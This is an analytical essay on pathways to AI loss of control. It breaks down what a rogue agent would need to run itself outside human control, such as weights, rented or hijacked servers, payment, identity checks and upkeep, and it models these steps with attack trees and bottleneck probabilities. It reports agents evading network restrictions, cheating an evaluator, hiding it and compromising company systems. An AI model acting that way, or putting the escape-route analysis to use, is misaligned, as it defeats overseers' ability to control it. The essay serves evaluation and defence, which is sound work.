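# Mundane bottleneck capabilities on pathways to AI loss of control

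## What would an AI system need to do to run and support itself outside human control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report, a survey of the evidence, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The scenarios are hypothetical, and specialists disagree widely about them. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

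In one scenario, an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) sets itself up on computers that nobody responsible for it knows about and keeps itself running there. That might take advanced skills such as hacking. It would also take a working email address and a way to pay for the server.

### Active and passive loss of control

People could lose control of AI passively or actively. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions, because their competitors do so or because they have come to trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. In active loss of control, a system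 bypasses or opposes human oversight, either by accident or because somebody designed it to. An agent that maintains itself on its own servers is an example of active loss of control, which is the subject of everything that follows.

Definitions also differ on how severe the outcome must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses a broader definition. It defines loss of control as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an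 autonomous AI system, and does not require that the situation be hard to reverse.

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that the company had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the episode and treats it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) replies that the panel has turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. The two readings partly overlap,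 since the panel grants that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. On the stricter definition, the incident was not loss of control, because people stopped it. It is also poor evidence about self-support, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs, and the panel's summary doesn't mention them renting or paying for a server.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, rather than setting a single threshold. Its scale runs from "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which covers only events such as human extinction. Self-support mainly affects persistence, because an agent that can pay for its own servers is harder to switch off, whether or not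 it does any damage while it runs.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual name for what such an agent would have to be able to do is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA): the set of abilities an AI agent needs to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. The term goes back to a 2023 report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They were then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a group now called METR. Their definition has four parts. The system can

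1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to obtain more computing power;
3. install itself on new systems and make improvements to itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

A system is capable of ARA "to the extent that" it can do all of these autonomously. ARA therefore comes in degrees, but it requires every one of these abilities, so an agent that writes excellent code but cannot obtain money falls short of it.

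Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left the ability to escape from the developer's computers off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone else had leaked or stolen the model. Thieves may also have trained the model further to bring out its abilities. The agent's remaining tasks would be much closer to running a small business than to breaching a secure computer system.

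They cared about the threshold because once a system can multiply outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what it might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Some of those copies could spend money on faster computation or on training a more capable successor. Even crude crimes such as blackmail become serious at that scale. The agents of 2023 were far below the threshold and completed only the easiest of the 12 test tasks.

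Later writers have used the term more loosely. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ARA is the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself in various circumstances, with no mention of money. A laboratory test in which a model copies files from one machine to another counts as evidence of ARA on that reading. On the 2023 reading it covers part of one item out of four. Some caution is therefore in order with any headline about self-replicating AI. Uuk and colleagues, who graded 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025, found only two that bore on autonomous replication. The two pointed in opposite directions, and the grade they gave this evidence was "speculative". (The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It is not an estimate of probability.)

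### What the agent would need, in order

The four-part definition can be unpacked into a list of practical needs, roughly in the order in which an agent would meet them.

1. A model to run. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds the file and suitable hardware can run it. Weights alone only turn input into output. The harness, which Kinniment and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that lets the model act as an agent. It gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model selects (running a command, say, or opening a web page), adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats. An agent without a copy of its weights could send its requests to a model on a company's servers, as the 2023 test agents did. The company could then cut it off.

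2. A machine. The harness will run on a cheap server. The weights of a large model need specialised processors with a great deal of memory, which the agent would have to rent, buy through someone else, or take over.

3. Money, or stolen resources in place of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, puts the two side by side: among the capabilities that could undermine human control it lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources".

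4. Accounts. Renting a server legitimately takes an account with a provider, which usually takes an email address and a means of payment, which in turn takes an account somewhere else.

5. Upkeep over weeks. Bills fall due, software crashes, a provider suspends an account. The agent has to notice each problem and deal with it, and to go on doing so long after the initial installation has succeeded.

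The numbered order is not strict. An agent needs an account to receive money and may need money to open an account, so starting with neither can be difficult.

An agent is most likely to meet a Know Your Customer (KYC) check when it opens an account. In this check, a bank, exchange or other provider confirms that a customer is a real, identified person or firm. The provider typically asks for an identity document and some evidence that the applicant is the person it describes. Banks do this largely because anti-money-laundering laws require it, while other businesses vary widely in how much they ask. Bengio and colleagues give identity checks for access to cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) as an example of a key step in self-replication that models could not reliably complete as of February 2026.

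They also doubted that agents could keep themselves running. They wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement will soon be out of date, since the length of task that agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the same report.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

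Whether a system would ever do any of this depends on its capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are easy to confuse. Capabilities are what the system can do. Propensities are what it tends to do, and so affect whether it would try. Affordances are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it, such as an internet connection or a funded cloud account. Stix and colleagues add permissions, the authorisations people give a system to use those resources and opportunities.

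The 2023 tests show that a model's capability to do a task can differ from its propensity to do it. The models had been trained to refuse unethical requests, and their refusals kept interrupting the work. In a single attempt at a phishing task (tricking a person into giving up a password), refusals made up about 6% of the agent's actions. Human overseers overrode the refusals because they wanted to measure ability. Passing such a test shows that an agent can do the task, but a separate experiment is needed to find out whether it would do so unprompted.

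Bengio and colleagues illustrate affordance by comparing a system that has access to cloud infrastructure with a customer service chatbot. The first system has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, which the chatbot would lack even if both ran on the same model.

The same three-way split appears across the field under different names. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers examine capabilities, propensities and affordances. The UN panel refers to a misaligned goal (one at odds with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the criminal-law terms means, motive and opportunity.

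METR asked those questions about the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether they could start a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. It concluded that the models plausibly had all three ingredients for a small rogue deployment, but at that time lacked the means (the capabilities) to make it highly robust. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

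For ordinary steps, though, capability is hard to separate from affordance. Suppose an agent opens an account in three attempts out of ten (an invented figure). That rate depends on the provider as well as the agent, and would change with a stricter or laxer provider even if the model stayed the same. A score on a mathematics exam does not depend on a provider in this way. That dependence is one reason to be careful about calling any such rate "the capability" of a system.

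### What makes a capability mundane

A capability is mundane here if most adults have it and evaluations rarely cover it. Examples include opening an account, proving one's identity, paying a bill and answering a query from a provider's support desk. Keeping a server running is a borderline case, because most adults have never done it but it is routine work for a junior technician.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) measured part of this neglect by sorting the questions in a set of widely used AI benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under the EU's rules. It found no questions on self-replication and self-improvement, which share a category, and five on autonomy. These benchmarks mostly consist of exam-style questions, so the result is weak evidence about the specialised tests that developers run on agents. Bengio and colleagues note that most leading developers now test new models for capabilities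 relevant to loss of control. But their table of such capabilities is weighted towards the striking ones: deception, persuasion, situational awareness and the evasion of oversight. It covers paying a bill only by implication, under ARA and general agentic skill.

Tasks that are easy for most adults can be hard for an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. These chores are also easy for people partly for reasons other than skill. An adult usually arrives at a bank with a face, a passport, an address and some financial history, none of which an AI agent has, however well it reasons.

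The central question is whether lacking ordinary skills like these would stop an AI system from running and supporting itself outside human control. If an agent must complete every step, its worst routine skill could matter more than its best technical one, and a regulator would learn more from testing whether it can open an account than from another hard coding benchmark. If the agent can get around the routine steps, the regulator would learn much less from that test. Finding out which is true requires a method for mapping how the steps depend on one another, and security engineers have two, attack trees and kill chains.

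Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require, and that capabilities may interact in ways that are not yet well understood. Somani and colleagues found the same lack of consensus in July 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current capabilities remain insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it adds little independent support. It also describes the recent experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities. An agent outside human control would have to use those capabilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet do this.

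## How do attack trees and kill chains break a loss-of-control scenario into steps?

A plain list of what an agent needs doesn't show which items the agent could do without. Security engineers have long had the same problem with human attackers, and they address it with attack trees, kill chains and matrices of attacker behaviour.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals, joined by AND (all are needed) or OR (any one is enough). *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be badly installed. OR joins these options. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which requires the attacker to listen AND to get the owner to say the combination aloud. The items at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does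 not break down further, are called leaves.

The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Strengthening the cheapest branch of an OR node therefore raises the node's cost only until another branch is cheaper. In Schneier's example of a safe, which uses invented prices, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. Giving that person a higher salary might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the attack would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could use threats instead.

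Schneier's longer example is an attack tree for PGP, a program for encrypting email. It shows that the length of the encryption key, which users worried about, hardly matters, because recording what someone types is far easier than breaking the encryption. A defender of PGP has to worry about the easiest branch of an OR, since an attacker needs only one branch to succeed. An agent trying to support itself has to complete every part of an AND, so it has to worry about the hardest part.

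Schneier advises drawing the tree, having someone else add what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He admits that the analyst may still forget an attack. In a loss-of-control scenario, leaving out a required step under an AND makes the agent look more capable than it is, while leaving out an alternative under an OR makes it look safely contained when it has another way through.

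### Kill chains

A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages an attacker must complete, each of which gives a defender a chance to intervene. The phrase comes from the US military, whose targeting doctrine runs through find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Three employees of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted it to long espionage campaigns against computer networks. The stages that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out are:

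1. reconnaissance, or choosing and researching a target;
2. weaponization, or packaging malicious code in something such as a document;
3. delivery, often by email;
4. exploitation, when the code runs;
5. installation of a lasting foothold;
6. command and control, a channel through which the attacker directs the machine;
7. actions on objectives, usually copying out data.

An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. Hutchins and his co-authors turned this into a planning table with a row for each stage and a column for each of six defensive actions: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Patching software, for example, goes in the "deny" column of the exploitation row. An empty cell is a gap the defender may want to fill.

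Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the method with three attempts by the same attackers over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, while investigating, discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the attackers reuse that exploit with new packaging and a new means of delivery, which gets them past the defences that worked in December, but at least one other defence holds. By June the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control. They conclude that a brilliant new exploit is wasted if the attacker's tools at the other stages are familiar.

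A kill chain adds order and time, which an attack tree leaves out. A defender who notices an intruder at stage five knows that the first four stages have already succeeded and can go back to find out how. But a chain doesn't show alternatives. It is in effect a single AND, which implies that breaking any one link stops the attack. That holds only if the attacker has no substitute for that link.

The kill chain's seven stages also describe a break-in. An agent that rented and paid for a server in the ordinary way would never reach "exploitation" because it would have nothing to exploit, and its steps would be more like the paperwork for setting up a business.

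### The ATT&CK matrix

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, takes a different approach in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains the catalogue's two main categories, tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's short-term aim, such as staying inside a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The ATT&CK matrix lists techniques in a column under each tactic, and the same technique can appear under several tactics.

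The first public version of ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Most entries come from publicly reported incidents, and some come from research published by professional security testers. Strom and colleagues argue that lists of stages such as Lockheed Martin's are too general to show the individual actions attackers take or to connect those actions with particular defences.

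They also warn against treating the matrix as a checklist. Some entries are also routine, innocent activities. Looking up a computer's network settings is listed as a technique because intruders do it, but technicians fixing a connection do it too, so an alarm every time would be useless. The warning applies especially to the steps an agent would need to support itself, since almost everyone who opens an account or pays for a server has an ordinary reason to.

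An attack tree shows whether an attacker can get around a step such as an identity check, and a kill chain shows what has to come before that step. A matrix records whether anyone has been seen getting past such a check, and by what general method. But the matrix has no ANDs or ORs, so an analyst cannot tell from it which techniques an attacker needs.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 specialists, also argues that ATT&CK and similar frameworks were designed for human attackers, whose methods change fairly slowly, and don't explain how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible. MITRE has begun to address the first criticism by including AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in its October release, but the second criticism still applies.

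### A worked tree

Suppose the goal is for a copy of the agent to run for a month on computing power its developer does not control. A simple attack tree for this goal has four necessary parts.

Goal: a month of running outside the developer's control (AND)

1. The weights (OR)
   - Somebody has already published or leaked them.
   - The agent copies them out of the developer's systems.
2. A machine for the month (OR)
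   - The agent rents one (AND)
     - an email address
     - a phone number
     - an identity check
     - a payment
   - A person provides one.
   - The agent takes one over without the owner's permission.
3. Installation of the weights and the harness
4. A restart after a crash

A route is a smallest set of steps that together reach the goal. "Smallest" means that the agent cannot drop any step from the set, and a route can still be long. With two ways to get the weights and three to get a machine, this tree has six routes. Two of them are:

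- Renting: published weights, email address, phone number, identity check, payment, installation, restart.
- Borrowing: published weights, a machine that a person provides, installation, restart.

The first route has seven steps and the second has four. The second omits all the paperwork, because the person who provides the machine has already done it.

A blocking set is a minimal set of steps whose failure closes every route to the goal. One blocking set here consists of passing the identity check, getting a machine from a person, and taking over a machine. If the agent fails at all three, it has no machine to run on, but succeeding at any one is enough to reach the goal if the other steps on that route also work.

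A bottleneck is a required step whose low success rate or high cost limits the success of the whole pathway. The identity check may well be a bottleneck on the renting route, but it isn't one for the whole tree, because an agent that fails the check can still try the other two ways to get a machine. The restart is on all six routes, so it forms a blocking set by itself, and an agent that cannot recover from a crash fails however it got its machine. An evaluator with time for only one test would learn more about the whole tree by testing the restart.

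The tree is simpler than the world in several ways. Some providers require less from customers, so their trees would need fewer leaves. "A payment" could be expanded into its own subtree, with ways to obtain money and an account to keep it in, which may require a second identity check. Both accounts might use the same email address, so losing it would damage two branches. An agent might also get through a month without a crash by luck.

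An attack tree only branches downwards, so it can't represent a circular dependency, such as an agent needing an account to get money and money to get an account. Adding leaves doesn't fix this. The analyst has to break the circle somewhere, for instance by assuming that the agent starts with a little money, and the answer may depend on where they break it.

### A threat matrix for rogue agents

In 2026 a cybersecurity practitioner posted an ATT&CK-style matrix of actions a rogue AI agent might take to replicate itself on unmonitored computers. The practitioner treated the agent as an intelligent insider, like a disloyal employee. He or she had led security at a growing company but had no formal training in AI safety, did not consider the list complete, and invited corrections.

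The matrix has 25 techniques under six tactics, in rough order of escalation:

1. discovery, in which the agent learns about itself and its surroundings;
2. defence evasion;
3. resource acquisition, covering funds, computing power and human help;
4. exfiltration, or copying weights or other data out;
5. replication on new machines;
6. persistence, or continuing to run when people try to stop it.

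Each technique has one of four labels for the evidence that agents can do it. Four techniques are "full", meaning that agents have completed them from start to finish, and 15 are "partial", meaning that agents have done part of them. Two are "theoretical", meaning that the literature has suggested them, and four are "proposed", meaning that only the author has suggested them.

Most entries are labelled "partial", which covers both agents that fail at the first obstacle and agents that fail at the last, so the labels don't separate the techniques very well. The note on acquiring funds is more useful for identifying bottlenecks than its "partial" label, because it records that agents could create cryptocurrency wallets but consistently failed Know Your Customer checks.

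The matrix's only technique for acquiring computing power is taking over other people's machines. None of its 25 entries covers renting a server, paying a recurring bill or restarting a program after a crash. ATT&CK is a catalogue of hostile acts, so a matrix modelled on it will tend to leave out lawful, mundane steps. Such steps make up most of the renting route in the worked tree.

Labels of this kind also go out of date quickly. The matrix rated recursive replication, in which each copy can make further copies, as "theoretical", but in May 2026 an experiment produced a chain of copies. The label was a poor fit even before then, because the capability had already been tested and not just suggested in the literature. According to the accompanying note, models scored near zero on the full task. The chain does not by itself demonstrate the full capability, because the author's definition also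 requires each copy to acquire its own resources.

Many of the matrix's labels rest on evaluations a year or more old, though it comes with a recommendation to retest every technique after each major model release. The tactic names also go out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explain that ATT&CK no longer has a Defense Evasion tactic for company networks, because MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

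MITRE uses its own evidence labels in ATLAS, a sister catalogue of attacks on AI systems. (The AI is usually the target in ATLAS, whereas it is the attacker in the rogue-agent matrix.) MITRE grades the maturity of each ATLAS technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades separate laboratory results from real-world events, whereas an agent can earn "full" in either a controlled test or a real attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases. A list of AI capabilities needs updating about that often, but monthly releases help only if somebody has run new tests.

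### Fault trees of AI catastrophe

Attack trees closely resemble fault trees, which safety engineers use to work out how a plant or vehicle might fail. A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and traces it down through ANDs and ORs to broken parts and human mistakes. Jackson and colleagues date the first large-scale use to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event "minimal cut sets". When the top event is an AI system getting out of control, these sets correspond to routes to that outcome, not to blocking sets, despite their name.

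The method reached AI catastrophe before there were agents to test. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global disaster. Near the top are six conditions, joined by AND:

- such a superintelligence is possible;
- people build the AI that starts the process;
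- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

If any one of the six is false, this particular catastrophe does not happen.

Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they judged many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They offered the tree as a way to see what could happen, which early signs to watch for and where people could intervene, and it works well for that. It is less useful for studying ordinary skills, since none of the six conditions concerns money, accounts or upkeep, which an AI able to dominate humanity could presumably manage.

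A June 2026 preprint puts the probability of humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It gives each of six threats, such as power-seeking and deceptive behaviour, a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. For each threat, it multiplies the starting probability by the probabilities that the barriers fail, then adds up the six results. It repeats this calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from set ranges.

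The inputs come from expert surveys, books and reports, and none is a measured failure rate. In many cases, according to the appendix, the source contains no such figure and the value is an inference. For example, the 60% chance that containment fails is based partly on online discussions of a role-playing game in which one person, playing an AI, tries to persuade another to release it.

The interval is therefore misleadingly narrow, largely because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. Some barriers, such as limits on computing power, appear under three different threats, and anyone who is too optimistic about such a barrier under one threat will probably be too optimistic about it under all three. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving all six starting probabilities to the ends of their ranges shifts the result to 8.2% or 17.9%,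 both well outside the stated interval.

Bayesian networks handle connected steps better because they let the chance of a later stage depend on what happened at an earlier one, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. These numbers should be easier to estimate for self-support than for catastrophe as a whole, because evaluators can run repeated trials of the steps in self-support, which they can't do for superintelligence. For example, they can have an agent attempt to restart a crashed server a thousand times.

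### The objection from system-theoretic safety analysis

Some safety engineers think that trees and chains are the wrong starting point. They favour an approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and its method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply both to AI. (This is Steve Barrett. The fault tree of 2016 was the work of Anthony Barrett.)

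STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a company or a machine, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback about its behavior. An accident happens when this loop no longer keeps the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works as intended, so a method that looks for broken components will find nothing in such cases.

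In STPA, the analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws the control loops, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out why each might occur. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially troublesome with AI, because an AI system may act much faster than the people supervising it.

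The worked tree has this weakness. Suppose a cloud provider reviews suspicious accounts carefully and always closes the right ones, but takes five weeks. The agent gets its month even though no check has failed, and no leaf of the tree covers how long the review takes. The provider might also notice something odd in the first week but have nobody at the AI developer to tell. Disputes about real incidents can concern the same issue. When Tucker, Dignum and Ericson blamed corporate oversight for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026, they were looking at the control loop, while the UN panel had concentrated on the agents.

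A defender of attack trees can accept all this and still use them, because the objection is strongest for accidents that nobody is trying to cause. An agent trying to support itself has a goal and must complete certain steps, whatever the state of the organisations around it. Poor management at a provider may explain why an identity check is easy to pass, but the agent still has to pass it or find another way to get a machine. The tree can also represent some organisational failures as changed values. If a provider cuts its fraud team, the analyst raises the chance of success at the affected leaf and recalculates, much as Schneier did with the price of a bribe.

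STPA can also miss hazards. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazard. They did not compare their method with the alternatives. The earlier study they cite in its favour found that STPA can catch causes that unstructured analysis misses, but a tree is a structured analysis, so this does not show that STPA would catch more than a tree. Their detailed analysis covers only a simple loop with a human controller. It leaves out the layers of management and regulation above that person, where many of the organisational failures would occur.

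The reply works less well for feedback. If a provider and an agent both learn from each account suspension, they will change each other's chances of success from week to week, and a tree with fixed values at its leaves cannot represent these changes. This hardly matters for a single attempt to open an account, but it might over a month of running the account, so a diagram of control loops would add most to the upkeep branch.

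## How can one tell which step is the limiting one?

An attack tree whose leaves are marked only "possible" or "impossible" doesn't show which step holds the agent back most. To find that step, the analyst needs a success rate for every leaf and a rule for combining the rates.

### Combining success rates

When AND joins the steps, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their success rates:

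P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each rate here is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. With these conditional rates the formula is exact, because it is the chain rule of probability, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out. Evaluators often measure each step separately, from a fresh start, and multiply those rates instead. This assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next.

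When OR joins the steps and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Under the first formula, long chains have a low chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a standard example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps right in a row.

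In a single chain, perfecting the weakest step helps most. Raising a step's success rate to 1 divides the chain's success rate by the step's old rate, so the step with the lowest rate gives the biggest gain. For example, a chain of three steps with success rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 succeeds 7.2% of the time. Perfecting the middle step raises this to 72%, while perfecting the first raises it only to 9% and the last only to 8%. A 10% relative improvement has the same effect at any step, so the weakest step matters most because it has the most room to improve.

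If there is only one route, a defender can block it at any step, so choosing where to defend is difficult only when there is more than one.

### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent has two ways to pay for a server. Both require a working email account, which the agent can open with probability 0.8 (all rates here are invented). Route A then requires it to pass an identity check (0.1) and make a card payment (0.9). Route B requires it to obtain cryptocurrency (0.3) and find a provider that accepts it (0.9).

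1. After the email account, route A works with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
2. Route B works with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
3. At least one of them works with probability 1 − 0.91 × 0.73, or about 0.34.
4. Multiplying by 0.8 for the email account gives about 0.27.

The analyst can now change one step at a time and recalculate, first assuming that the agent always succeeds at that step and then that it always fails.

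| Step | Success rate now | Overall success if the agent is perfect at it | Overall success if it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account (both routes) | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Identity check (A) | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Card payment (A) | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Obtaining cryptocurrency (B) | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Finding a provider (B) | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The identity check limits the agent most, because perfecting it raises overall success from 0.27 to 0.74. Yet an unbeatable identity check lowers overall success only to 0.22, since the agent was mostly succeeding by route B anyway. Blocking email accounts lowers it to zero, although the agent is already good at opening them and would gain little from getting better. The step that limits the agent is therefore not always the best place for a defence. An evaluator who wants early warning of a jump in ability should look at the third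 column, and a provider or regulator deciding what to block should look at the fourth. (They would also have to count the cost to legitimate customers, which for a ban on new email accounts would be enormous.)

Obtaining cryptocurrency is nearly as limiting as the identity check, and blocking it hinders the agent far more. Sorting the steps by success rate would have made the identity check seem much more limiting than obtaining cryptocurrency.

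A step can also stop being the bottleneck without the agent getting better at it. If the agent first learns to obtain cryptocurrency reliably, overall success rises to 0.73. Learning to pass the identity check every time then adds only 0.06, whereas it would have added 0.47 before. Any claim that a step is the bottleneck therefore needs to include a date and a description of the agent's other options.

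*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, a 2021 paper on the mathematics of these diagrams, stresses that the right calculation depends on whether branches share steps. If the analyst includes the email account in each route's success rate and then combines the two routes as if they were independent, one email account is counted as two separate chances. With a perfect identity check, this gives 0.78 instead of 0.74. The error is small here, but it grows with the number of routes that rely on the same step.

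The choice of summary figure matters too. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) lists the probability of the most likely attack and the cost of the cheapest one among the usual measures. In the example, the most likely route is B, at 0.22, which is lower than the agent's overall chance because it ignores route A. The overall figure of 0.27 is itself too high if the two routes tend to fail together, for instance because the same fraud-detection service monitors both. If route A never works unless route B would have worked as well, route A adds nothing and the overall chance is 0.22.

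### Retries

An agent that fails a step may try again. If it has a 10% chance of passing an identity check on each independent try, its chance of passing at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In the example, that would raise overall success from 0.27 to 0.68, most of the gain it would get from never failing the check. When tries are unlimited and take few resources, a low success rate on a single try is weak evidence of a bottleneck.

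Repeated attempts at an identity check are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose the 10% is an average across providers, half of which let the agent through 20% of the time while the rest never do. An agent that picks a provider at random and tries 20 times there has a 49% chance of success, not 88%. It would do better by moving from provider to provider, unless they share information about rejected applicants. Bans matter even more. An agent that gets three tries before a permanent ban has a 27% chance, and one that gets a single try has a 10% chance.

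Estimating the effect of retries from a small test introduces another error. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that putting a measured success rate into the retry formula gives a biased answer. Say an agent passes two trials out of ten and the evaluator wants its chance of at least one success in five tries. The formula gives 67%. The unbiased method calculates the share of all possible five-trial sets from the ten that contain at least one success, which is 78%. The formula's estimate is too low on average, so an evaluator who uses it will tend to underrate a persistent agent. Neither calculation allows for bans, since both treat the trials as independent.

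Some steps have to succeed every time. An agent needs to open an email account only once, so retries improve its chances, but it has to pay every bill. If it pays a weekly bill correctly 90% of the time, it gets through four weeks without a missed payment about 66% of the time, and that chance falls with each additional week.

Even for good models, there can be a large gap between succeeding at a task at least once in several attempts and succeeding every time. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. Depending on the model, at least one attempt succeeded on 85% to 92% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 42% to 86%. Models that perform almost equally well when they can retry freely therefore differ greatly in reliability. Wan and colleagues add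 that an agent whose actions have real effects "does not get free retries". A rejected identity document or a bounced payment, for example, leaves a record.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction by reporting both the chance of at least one success and the chance of repeated success, based on 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. An evaluator of self-support would need to decide which figure applies to each step.

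### Bottlenecks measured by cost

When an agent can retry a step, a lower success rate also means a higher average cost per success. If each try costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the agent pays c ÷ p on average for each success. A step that works one time in ten at $1 a try costs $10 per success, while one that works nine times in ten at $500 a try costs about $556. For an agent with little money, the second step is the bottleneck despite its higher success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis of how to score AI models on security challenges, similarly argues that success rates alone give an incomplete picture and that evaluators should also report a cost measure.

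Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. The paper presents a four-step evaluation method based on cost.
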